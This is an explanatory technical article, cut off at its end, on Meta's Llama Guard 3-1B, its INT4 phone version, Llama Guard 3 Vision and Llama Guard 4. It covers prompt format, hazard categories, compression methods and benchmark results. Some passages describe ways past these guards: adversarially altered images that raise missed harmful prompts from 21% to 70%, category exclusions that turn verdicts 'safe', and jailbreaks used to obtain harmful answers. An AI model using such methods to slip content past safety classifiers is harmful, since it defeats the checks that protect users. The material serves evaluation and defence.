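# Llama Guard 3-1B, Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4: Meta's small and multimodal safety classifiers

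## What the classifiers do and how they are scored

Llama Guard is a family of safety classifiers made by Meta, which also develops the Llama language models. Each classifier is a guard model, meaning that it checks the messages going into or coming out of another AI model and labels them safe or unsafe. The guard runs separately from the chatbot, and Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) note in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* that it need not share the chatbot's architecture or weights. The application determines what happens after a message is labelled, and may block the user's message or withhold the chatbot's answer. Meta publishes the weights, so developers can run the classifiers on their own hardware and train them further.

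Meta (2023) announced the first Llama Guard on December 7, 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it in *Llama Guard*. They started with Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on about 10,500 labelled pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's answer.

### The models and their sizes

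Later versions had to fit on a phone or take in images along with text. To cut their size, Meta used pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, such as layers or neurons; quantization, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. The phone version of Llama Guard 3-1B uses all three, and its suffix, INT4, refers to its 4-bit integer weights. Llama Guard 3 Vision is a Llama model that reads images, fine-tuned on conversations about pictures (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*). Llama Guard 4 is a pruned form of the much larger Llama 4 Scout. The table also includes Llama Guard 3-8B, the text-only model the others are compared with.

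| Model | Released | Base model | Parameters | Memory | Input | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | July 23, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 14.9 GB | text | eight |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | September 25, 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 billion | 2.8 GB | text | the same eight |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | September 25, 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1 billion | 0.44 GB | text | the same eight |
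| Llama Guard 3 Vision | September 25, 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 11 billion | about 22 GB (estimate) | text with one image | English |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 29, 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | 24 GB graphics card | text, alone or with several images | the same eight for text; English beside images |

The 2024 dates are for the Llama releases that the classifiers accompanied, and come from the licences in PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* and *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. The last date is when Meta published *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025), which announced Llama Guard 4. The eight languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

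The memory figures measure different things. Fedorov and colleagues give the size of the stored weights for the three text models. Hugging Face (2025), the company whose site distributes the models, gives the graphics memory on which Llama Guard 4 can run. Chi and colleagues give no figure for Vision, so the one in the table is 11 billion parameters multiplied by two bytes each. The 1B's base model has about 1.2 billion parameters, but it uses one block of them at both the input and the output. The phone software has to store that block twice, so the stored parameter count is higher.

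### One classification, step by step

All the models work on the format that Inan and colleagues introduced. The developer, usually through a ready-made function, assembles one long text with four parts:

1. The task, which names the role to judge: "User" for the person or "Agent" for the chatbot.
2. The list of unsafe categories, each with a code and, if the developer wishes, a description.
3. The conversation. For prompt classification (judging the user's message) the chatbot's answer must be absent. For response classification (judging the answer) both must be there, because the question gives the answer its context.
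4. The output format, with an instruction to assess only the last message from the named role.

The classifier then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as any language model does. The first line is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. When Hugging Face ran Llama Guard 4 on the question "how do I make a bomb?", the output was "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

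Inan and colleagues show why the role matters with an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The verdict on this conversation depends on the role named in the task, because the question is safe but the answer is unsafe. The content-moderation services of 2023 did not distinguish between the two roles, which is one reason Inan and colleagues built a new tool.

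A developer can check prompts, responses or both. According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, reposted on Hugging Face as *project-free-llama/Llama-Guard-4-12B*, checking the prompt catches unsafe requests before the chatbot responds, while checking only the response gives the chatbot a chance to handle such a request well and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced safety violations more than checking responses did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

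The model assigns a probability to its answer of "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's card for the 8B model, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, takes the probability of the first token as the score for "unsafe" and compares it with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more safe content. The wrapper documented in Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* doesn't let developers choose a threshold, because it looks for the word "unsafe" in the output and returns no score.

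A developer can change the category list without retraining the model because the list is part of the input. The model card for the 1B, reposted on Hugging Face as *project-free-llama/Llama-Guard-3-1B*, includes code for leaving out chosen categories, such as S6, and for replacing the standard list with the developer's own, where S1 can mean whatever the developer writes beside it. Inan and colleagues prepared the first Llama Guard for such changes during training. In some examples they removed categories that the message did not violate. In others they removed exactly the violated ones and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

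When Hugging Face ran the bomb question through Llama Guard 4 again with S9, S2 and S1 excluded, the output changed to "safe". All three probably had to be excluded because S2 includes weapons crimes and S1 includes terrorism. A verdict of "safe" therefore means only that the classifier found no violation of the categories it was given.

### The hazards on the standard list

The first Llama Guard had six categories of Meta's own. Llama Guard 3 and 4 follow the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, with 13 kinds of harmful content. In brief:

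- S1, violent crimes: terrorism, murder, assault, cruelty to animals
- S2, non-violent crimes: fraud, theft, drug and weapons offences, hacking
- S3, sex-related crimes: trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution
- S4, child sexual exploitation
- S5, defamation: false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation
- S6, specialized advice: financial, medical or legal advice, or assurances that something dangerous is safe
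- S7, privacy: nonpublic personal information that could endanger someone's security
- S8, intellectual property: violations of other people's rights
- S9, indiscriminate weapons: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive
- S10, hate: demeaning people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability
- S11, suicide and self-harm, including disordered eating
- S12, sexual content: erotica
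- S13, elections: false information about how, when or where to vote

Llama Guard 4 adds S14, code interpreter abuse, for text only. It covers attempts to misuse a chatbot's ability to run programs, such as by breaking out of the isolated environment where the code runs. Meta added this category to the MLCommons list. Llama Guard 3-8B also has it, but Meta warns in the Llama Guard 3 edition of its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* that it did not optimise the 1B for S14, and directs developers who need the category to the 8B.

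A developer who pastes Meta's full category descriptions into the input asks for a slightly different policy from the one on the model cards. The descriptions, published in the Llama Guard 4 edition of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, count negative stereotypes as hate, whereas the model cards include only content that demeans or dehumanizes. They also treat any sensitive personal information about private individuals as a privacy violation, whereas the cards include it only if it could undermine someone's security.

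Meta warns in the model cards for Llama Guard 3-1B and Llama Guard 4 that classifying content about defamation, intellectual property and elections may require factual, up-to-date knowledge beyond the text of the conversation. Chi and colleagues repeat the warning for Llama Guard 3 Vision. For example, polling stations close at different times in different states, and election dates change from year to year. The classifier relies on what it learned in training and does not look anything up. Meta recommends more complex systems for applications where these hazards matter a great deal and calls Llama Guard a good baseline for general use.

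### Recall, precision, F1 and false positive rate

Most scores in Meta's papers and model cards use one of four measures. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

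Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones, and the guard has a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. The guard flags 90 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones. Half of the 180 flagged messages are harmless, so precision is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.64.

Recall and FPR are good here but F1 is low, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones. With the same recall and FPR, the guard would flag 450 of 500 harmful messages and 50 of 500 harmless ones, for a precision and an F1 of 0.90. If only 10 of 1,000 messages were harmful, it would catch 9 and raise 99 false alarms, and F1 would fall to about 0.15. An F1 from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in a service where nearly everyone asks harmless questions, and the FPR is more useful.

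F1 scores from different tests cannot be compared either, even for the same model. Llama Guard 3-8B had an English F1 of 0.939 on Meta's internal test in 2024, but only about 0.53 on another in-house test reported in 2025. The second figure is derived from the Llama Guard 4 card, which gives the new model an English F1 of 0.61 and says this is 0.08 higher than the 8B's score. The 2025 figure covers only response classification and gives each hazard category equal weight. Meta has kept both tests private.

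### Whose policy the labels follow

Which test items count as harmful also depends on the policy used to label them. Meta notes in the 1B model card that each classifier is built on its own policy and should do better on data labelled under a similar one.

Inan and colleagues scored the first Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds (1 is perfect). On prompts from Meta's own test, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. On 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856. The scores by category help to explain the difference between the two tests. In Meta's test, OpenAI's service scored 0.035 on prompts about guns and illegal weapons and 0.085 on prompts about controlled substances. None of the service's eleven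 categories covered either subject, so these scores are little evidence of how well it applies its own rules.

This should make readers careful with Meta's comparisons between Llama Guard and GPT-4. On Meta's 2024 test, Llama Guard 3-1B had an English F1 of 0.899 and GPT-4 had 0.805. But GPT-4 had only the MLCommons hazards in its instructions, as Fedorov and colleagues acknowledge, while Llama Guard had been trained on many examples showing where Meta draws the line in doubtful cases. On XSTest, a public test of exaggerated caution, the 1B model card gives GPT-4 the higher score (0.895 against 0.821), although GPT-4 still flagged more of the harmless items (0.128 against 0.068). Some of Meta's reported lead is very probably due to policy, though one public test cannot show how much. By 2025 Meta had stopped making such comparisons. It left competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 card on the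 grounds that their models do not follow the policy its classifier was trained on.

The same objection applies to outsiders who report poor results for Llama Guard. They usually test it on public datasets that have their own rules, so some of the errors they count will be disagreements about what is harmful. Mozilla.ai's results for Llama Guard 3 range from an F1 of 0.765 on the Aegis dataset to 0.891 on JailbreakBench. That range probably reflects differences in policy as well as in difficulty and the share of harmful items.

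An outside tester can narrow the gap by putting the dataset's own categories into the input. On OpenAI's data, Inan and colleagues got 0.837 from Llama Guard with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 after adding descriptions and two to four examples for each category. The last score was higher than that of OpenAI's own service. These results are from a 7-billion-parameter model on a single dataset, and a model with a fifth as many parameters may not follow a new policy as readily. Still, an outside score for Llama Guard is more informative when the tester reports which categories the classifier was given.

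## Llama Guard 3-1B and its phone version: how the model was shrunk and what it cost

Meta released two models under the name Llama Guard 3-1B. The plain 1B is the full Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned as a classifier. Its 1.5 billion parameters take up 2.8 GB at two bytes each (with 1,024³ bytes to the gigabyte). The phone version, called INT4, is a smaller network with 4-bit weights and takes up 440 MB. The outside tests described below used the plain 1B, so their results do not apply to the phone version.

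Meta trained both models on the same kind of data. According to its model card on Hugging Face, the English part consists of prompts from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of conversations, with answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta added human and synthetic conversations in other languages. It also included harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, to reduce false positives. Meta still advises developers to consider the 8B model if they have the resources to run it.

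### Removing layers and neurons

Llama 3.2 1B represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers and passes it through 16 layers, also called blocks. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and is 8,192 neurons wide. Meta cut the model to 12 layers and each MLP to 6,400 neurons.

To choose what to remove, Meta ran about 1,000 batches of inputs through the model and recorded two measures. The first scores whole layers:

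importance of a layer = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is a token's vector as it enters the layer and y is the vector as it leaves. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A layer with high similarity hardly changes the vector, so its importance is close to 0 and the model can probably do without it. Fedorov and colleagues mistakenly reverse this relation in their paper.

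The second measure scores single neurons in the MLPs:

importance of a neuron = average of ‖h‖

Here h is the list of values the neuron outputs over a stretch of text, and ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Pruning removes neurons with small outputs first.

These cuts account for the entire drop in parameters. A full layer has about 61 million parameters, so removing four saves 243 million. Narrowing the MLPs in the other twelve saves another 132 million, bringing the model from 1,498 million to 1,123 million. Neither measure tests whether the classifier's verdicts change. Meta had to fine-tune the pruned model to recover accuracy.

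### Storing weights in four bits

Four bits can represent only 16 values, here the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Meta divided the weights into groups of 256 and gave each group a scaling factor s, chosen so that the 16 steps cover the group's range. A weight w then becomes

q = round(w / s), limited to between −8 and 7

and the network computes with s × q in place of w. If s is 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.053 becomes 3 and the network uses 0.06.

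Rounding a finished model in this way can do a lot of damage, so Meta used quantization-aware training, in which the network computes with rounded weights during training and can learn to compensate for the errors. The software also rounds the activations (the numbers passed between layers) that enter each linear layer, which multiplies them by a table of weights. It rounds them to 8 bits, using a separate scale for each token, calculated as the model runs. Other calculations stay at 16 bits.

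The embedding table, which turns each input token into a vector, also has 4-bit weights. It holds about 263 million parameters, so storing them in 4 bits shrinks the table from 525 MB to 131 MB. Fedorov and colleagues give a group size of 32 for the embeddings, but the INT4 model card on Hugging Face gives 256 for both the embeddings and the linear layers.

### Cutting the output layer to 20 tokens

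A general language model needs an output for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 here. A Llama Guard verdict uses only about 20 of them, such as "safe", "unsafe", "S" and the digits. Meta kept the connections to those 20 and deleted the rest, which reduced the output layer from 262.6 million parameters to 40,960 (2,048 × 20). The software then expands the 20 scores back into a list of the original length, so programs written for the full model still work.

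Of all the cuts, this one reduces accuracy the least, because a normal verdict doesn't use the deleted outputs. It does limit the model to its answer format. A developer can still redefine what S1 means, but would have to restore the output layer to train the phone version to explain its verdicts in words.

Subtracting the 262.6 million output weights from 1,123 million parameters leaves about 860 million, which occupy 430 MB at half a byte each. At two bytes each, the scaling factors would add about 7 MB with groups of 256 throughout, or about 21 MB with groups of 32 for the embeddings. The first total is closer to the reported 440 MB, though differences in how the file is packed could also explain a few megabytes.

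### Learning from the 8B model

Meta fine-tuned the small model on examples with one correct answer each, and also used distillation, which trains it to match the probabilities that the larger Llama Guard 3-8B produces. If the 8B model gives a message a 60% chance of being unsafe, the small model learns that the case is borderline as well as which label to choose.

Fedorov and colleagues found that distillation raised F1 by 0.013. The introduction to their paper names a different teacher, but the model card confirms that it was Llama Guard 3-8B. The card describes the improvement as substantial, but it is small compared with the differences between languages in Meta's results. It is still worth having because distillation doesn't make the model larger or slower.

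### How long a verdict takes on a phone

Fedorov and colleagues ran the INT4 model on the processor of a Motorola Razr, an Android phone. The first token of the verdict appeared within 2.5 seconds, and the model then generated at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict such as "unsafe" with one category code takes about five tokens. The last four add at most 0.13 seconds, so the model spends about 95% of the total time processing the input.

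Faster generation would therefore help very little. Shortening the input would help more, and a developer can do this by leaving out categories the application does not need. Checking both the user's message and the chatbot's answer means running the classifier twice, which could add about five seconds to an exchange.

A much smaller filter can be far quicker. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier with 15 million parameters, trained to decide whether a chatbot on a phone should answer a prompt. Its average times on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21 ranged from about 105 to 157 milliseconds. These times are roughly a twentieth of the INT4 model's upper limit, although the phones and prompts were different.

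LiteLMGuard also does less. It gives a yes-or-no decision without a hazard category, and because it reads only prompts, it cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. Nakka and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of Llama Guard models running on servers, but left out the 1B and INT4 versions. The INT4 model runs on the phone, so it is a counterexample to their argument that guards derived from large language models defeat the purpose of on-device AI because they require sending data to a server. A developer who can accept a delay of two or three seconds can use the INT4 model to classify responses while keeping conversations private.

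### What Meta measured

The model card gives F1 and false positive rate (FPR) on Meta's private 2024 test and on XSTest. XSTest is a public test of English prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, with harmful prompts included for contrast. Each cell shows F1 first and FPR second.

| Test | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.904 / 0.084 |
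| French | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.873 / 0.072 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.845 / 0.036 | 0.835 / 0.145 |
| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.680 / 0.057 | 0.564 / 0.114 |
| Italian | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.763 / 0.114 | 0.830 / 0.109 |
| Spanish | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.837 / 0.083 | 0.852 / 0.104 |
| Thai | 0.834 / 0.030 | 0.749 / 0.078 | 0.831 / 0.114 |
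| Vietnamese | 0.890 / 0.034 | 0.723 / 0.130 | 0.792 / 0.171 |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 0.048 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.833 / 0.121 |
| XSTest | 0.884 / 0.044 | 0.821 / 0.068 | 0.737 / 0.152 |

On Meta's English test, performance drops from the 8B model to the 1B, which wrongly flags 90 of every 1,000 harmless items, compared with 40 for the 8B. The INT4 version is less than a sixth the size of the 1B but performs about as well, even slightly better.

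The phone version (INT4) compares less well with the plain 1B in languages other than English. Fedorov and colleagues state that it matches or beats the plain 1B in five of eight such languages, but their table shows only four on F1 (Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese). The claim of five may be left over from a count that included Thai, where the model card also shows a gain. The phone version also has a higher false positive rate in six of the eight languages. In German the rate rises from 0.036 to 0.145 while F1 falls by only 0.01, so a developer who looked at F1 alone would miss a fourfold increase in false alarms.

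For Hindi, the model card gives the INT4 version an F1 of 0.564, but the later paper gives 0.782. Meta must have changed the model, the test or the scoring in between, so a developer with an older copy of the weights cannot safely assume the higher score applies to it.

The XSTest results, which appear only on the model card, are the clearest sign that compression reduced accuracy in English. The test has 250 harmless prompts, and the published rates imply that the 8B flagged 11 of them, the 1B 17 and the INT4 version 38. F1 fell from 0.821 for the 1B to 0.737 for the INT4 version, although the two scored about the same on Meta's private English test. The INT4 version seems to have kept its accuracy on conversations like those it was trained on but lost some of its ability to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones that contain alarming words. For an app whose users often ask about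 medicines or crime fiction, XSTest is probably a better guide than Meta's test.

### Outside tests of the plain 1B

Two outside teams found that the plain 1B performed far worse than Meta's figures suggest. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama Guard with DuoGuard, their family of small classifiers that first appeared in 2025, on six safety benchmarks in English, French, German and Spanish. The 1B's average F1 was about 0.45 in all four languages. In English it scored 0.452, against 0.634 for Llama Guard 3-8B.

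Deng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B, the base model of Llama Guard 3-1B, on their own data, and it reached 0.757 in English, so a model of this size can do much better on these benchmarks. However, the comparison favours DuoGuard because its training data included the training portions of two of the six benchmarks, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They removed examples that overlapped with the test items, but the model could still learn what those datasets label as safe or unsafe.

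*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3-1B, Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 4 on six existing multilingual benchmarks and a new one, BabelSafe. The new benchmark's items follow rules drawn from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings. Its "seed" queries fairly plainly break or respect a rule. Its "refined" queries either hide a violation in professional language or mention a dangerous subject for a legitimate purpose.

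| Model | Average F1, existing benchmarks | Recall / FPR, seed queries | Recall / FPR, refined queries | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.053 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.111 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.279 |

The times are averages over all the benchmarks, measured on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. The 1B took about half as long as the 8B, saving 0.06 seconds, which matters more to a service handling millions of messages than to one user. Llama Guard 4's average would drop to about 0.21 seconds without one dataset, on which it took 0.955 seconds per item.

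On BabelSafe, the 1B flagged close to 45% of both harmful and harmless items, including responses and prompts rewritten to evade detection. Its recall and false positive rate were therefore nearly equal, so a flag gave almost no information about whether an item was harmful. Randomly labeling 45% of the items "unsafe" would give about the same result.

A difference in policy cannot easily explain this. BabelSafe's rules go beyond the MLCommons hazards, so one would expect Llama Guard to miss many violations but flag few harmless items. The 8B's results fit that pattern, but the 1B's labels appear unrelated to the input.

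The XSTest results strengthen the suspicion. Meta and Deng and colleagues both report an F1 of 0.884 for the 8B, but for the 1B, Meta reports 0.821 and Deng and colleagues report 0.434. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, so flagging a random 45% of each would give an F1 of about 0.45.

One possible cause is the way the testers passed messages to the model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows the conversation placed between two markers in the input. A ready-made template usually assembles this input. Meta's sample code for the 1B passes each message to that template as a list of parts labelled as text, whereas general-purpose samples on the same Hugging Face page pass the message as a plain string. If the template skipped plain strings, the classifier would receive an empty conversation every time. With random sampling switched on, it would answer "unsafe" at about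 the same rate for harmful and harmless items.

That would fit the numbers, but neither team reports which form it used, so the cause is unknown. If so, the 1B's time in the table is also too low, because an empty conversation takes less time to process. Anyone repeating the tests can check by printing the assembled input before it is passed to the classifier.

Mozilla.ai found that Llama Guard 3 performed far better than random, with an F1 of 0.841 on OpenAI's moderation data and a false positive rate of 0.028 on XSTest. Its software supports both the 1B and the 8B, and it doesn't state which one produced these results. The 1B is more likely, because the licence listed for the default model is the 1B's. Until someone repeats the tests with a documented input format, an F1 near 0.45 is weak evidence about what the 1B can do when it runs correctly.

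Llama Guard 3-1B came first in one outside test. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) gave ten Llama models 100 adversarial prompts based on a list of security risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 76 and the 8B version flagged 33. Llama 3.2 1B, which was not trained as a safety classifier, flagged 73. The test had no harmless prompts, so a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have scored 100.

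## Llama Guard 3 Vision: judging conversations about an image

When a conversation includes an image, the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on what the image shows. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" alongside a picture of several objects. If the objects include a lamp and an illegal gun, the question is harmful only if it means the gun, and even a classifier that sees the picture may be unable to tell which object the user means. The chatbot's answer often makes this clear, so Chi and colleagues recommend response classification in such cases.

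Llama Guard 3 Vision can judge either a user's message and image together or the chatbot's text answer to them. Meta does not intend it for images alone or text alone, and recommends Llama Guard 3-8B or Llama Guard 3-1B for text-only conversations.

### Building the classifier

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B Vision for 3,600 steps. People wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta's Llama models wrote harmless and harmful answers. Meta obtained the harmful answers with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a chatbot's safety training. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, labelled the examples. The final dataset had 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification.

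Meta also reused text-only conversations from the Llama Guard 3 training set and attached a dummy image to each. This gave the model more examples of the hazards in the input format used in deployment. It may also have taught the model to ignore the image when the text is enough to decide.

The classifier accepts one image per prompt, and the software rescales that image into four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels. Chi and colleagues warn that accuracy may vary with the original image's size, and small print in a large screenshot could become unreadable. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card*, as hosted by Microsoft, gives a size of 224 by 224 pixels, but a later copy agrees with the paper.

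According to the documentation in Meta's *Llama Guard 3*, Llama Guard 3 Vision does not support images made with generative AI. The licence also does not give individuals and companies based in the European Union the rights to use Llama 3.2's multimodal models, although people there may use products that contain them.

Meta altered the training examples in two ways that Inan and colleagues had used for the first Llama Guard. It removed from the input a random number of the categories that the example didn't violate, which keeps the model from memorising all 13 and ignoring the list. It also shuffled the category numbers, which keeps the model from learning, for instance, that S9 always means weapons.

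Neither change makes the "safe" or "unsafe" label depend on the list, since a conversation keeps its label when unrelated categories are removed. For the first Llama Guard, Meta also removed the violated categories from some examples and changed the label to "safe", but Chi and colleagues describe no such examples for Vision. A developer who deletes a category to allow that kind of content should check that Vision labels it "safe".

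### Identifying people in photographs

Meta widened the privacy category, S7, to include answers that try to identify a real person from any visual clue in an image. If a user uploads a photo of a woman and asks "What makes her famous?", the classifier should flag an answer that tries to say who she is, even if the answer is wrong.

That example suggests the rule has no exception for famous people, so a chatbot that names a president in a news photo breaks it. The developer of a museum guide or a picture archive would probably want to rewrite or remove S7. Flags for naming famous people would count as false alarms in an outside test without this rule.

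### What Meta measured

Chi and colleagues compared Vision with two OpenAI models on a private test set labelled under the MLCommons taxonomy.

| Task | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| Prompts | GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
| Prompts | GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Responses | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
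| Responses | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |
| Responses | GPT-4o mini | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.313 |

Vision missed about 38% of the harmful prompts but only 8% of the harmful responses. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguity of prompts that combine text with a picture.

GPT-4o caught more of the harmful prompts but also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. This is partly because OpenAI's models sometimes refused to classify an item, and Meta counted each refusal as "unsafe". That raises the FPR when the item is harmless and the recall when it is harmful. Readers can't correct the figures for this without the number of refusals. As in Meta's comparison of the 1B with GPT-4, only the Llama Guard model was trained on Meta's labels.

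The published rates imply that about 41% of the test prompts and 30% of the test responses were harmful. If Vision had the same recall and false positive rate in a service where only 1% of prompts and responses were harmful, about 11% of the flagged prompts and 37% of the flagged responses would be harmful.

F1 on responses varied by category, from 0.698 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons. The next lowest scores were 0.764 for specialized advice and 0.797 for sex crimes. Failing to flag a harmful response is arguably most serious for child exploitation, but F1 alone can't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

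Defamation scored 0.967 and elections 0.957, which is surprising because Meta warns that both may require up-to-date facts. Perhaps the violations in the test conversations were clear from the wording alone, as in a request to invent a scandal. A plausible but wrong polling date would be harder to catch.

### Manipulated images

Chi and colleagues also tested whether someone could get harmful content past the classifier by altering the image. They used 100 harmful conversations and had full access to the model's weights, as anyone who downloads it does. With slightly altered images, the share of harmful prompts that Vision labelled safe rose from 21% to 70%. For harmful responses, the share rose from 6% to 22%, and to at most 27% when the alterations had no limit.

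Chi and colleagues conclude that Vision judges a response mainly by the chatbot's words, which stay the same when the user's picture is altered. They advise developers to check both prompts and responses. For safety-critical applications, they suggest limiting access to images or adding a text-only guard.

Relying on the words could also lead the classifier to miss a harmful answer. If the chatbot replies "Yes, most hardware shops sell it", only the earlier conversation and the picture can show whether anything is wrong.

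### Outside tests and the limits of policy mismatch

Vision did much worse on public datasets. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the paper's own guard, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The test for conversations about images used 3,282 items from SPA-VL, a public dataset of questions about pictures with answers from chatbots. The table gives F1 and includes Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general model that reads images but is not specially trained as a guard.

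| Test | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses about images (SPA-VL) | 0.414 | text only | 0.600 | 0.732 |
| Text responses (five datasets) | 0.593 | 0.650 | 0.623 | 0.794 |
| Prompts with images (SPA-VL) | 0.549 | text only | 0.660 | 0.856 |
| Text prompts (six datasets) | 0.672 | 0.685 | 0.580 | 0.799 |
| Images alone | 0.005 | text only | 0.439 | 0.708 |

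The score of 0.414 on responses about images is less than half the 0.938 that Meta reported. Some of the gap must come from differences in policy. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes false beliefs, influence operations, manipulation and erosion of trust in public information among its harms, and Meta's list has no real counterpart to these four. They make up about 19% of the questions in SPA-VL's training set.

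By a rough calculation, the missing categories alone cannot account for a score of 0.414. If the test had the same mix, and Vision missed every harmful answer in those four categories but kept its recall of 0.916 on the rest, with a precision of 0.95, F1 would be about 0.83. If it also missed everything in SPA-VL's "toxic" category, which overlaps only partly with Meta's hate category, F1 would still be about 0.76.

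The labels may account for more. SPA-VL records which of two answers is better, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeAtlas-VL* is different from labelling each answer safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the training set, and it classified only 42% of the rejected answers as unsafe. By that classifier's judgments, a tester who treated every rejected answer as harmful would mislabel more than half of them. How Liu and colleagues converted the preferences into labels could therefore greatly affect the scores.

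The text results help to separate these causes. Llama Guard 3-8B follows nearly the same policy as Vision and is among the models Meta recommends for text, yet it averaged only 0.650 on text responses. Disagreements about what is harmful can evidently lower scores considerably even without an image. Vision scored 0.057 lower still, perhaps because Meta did not design it for text alone. On SafeRLHF, one of the five text datasets, Vision scored 0.417 and the 8B model 0.444, so a score near 0.41 does not prove that the image caused the errors.

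Meta's policy also explains most of the failure on images alone. Its hazard categories cover what a conversation encourages or reveals, so a photograph of a gun is safe under its rules. Vision's F1 of 0.005 is a good reason not to use it to screen uploaded pictures, but it is little evidence of how well the model judges the conversations Meta built it for.

A second team's results are harder to explain by policy. The SingGuard Team at Ant Group, which develops a competing guard, tested Vision separately for *SingGuard* (2026). Vision scored 0.427 on SPA-VL, close to Liu and colleagues' result. It averaged 0.410 over eight tests that combine images and text, compared with 0.835 for GPT-5.1. On one of those tests, VLSBench, Vision scored 0.073 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.883.

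VLSBench contains only unsafe requests, as Wang and colleagues note, so an F1 of 0.073 means Vision flagged about 4% of them. Meta's policy could explain such a low rate only if its list of harms left out nearly all of those in VLSBench. It seems more likely that Vision often fails to combine what the picture shows with what the user asks. Results vary widely, however, and Vision averaged 0.733 in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which tests how well models detect unsafe reasoning about images.

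A tester could measure the effect of policy by putting SPA-VL's categories into the classifier's input, as Inan and colleagues did with OpenAI's. Any rise in the score would be due to policy. The model's own weakness would explain at most the remaining gap, since some labels may be wrong.

### Written reasoning and speed

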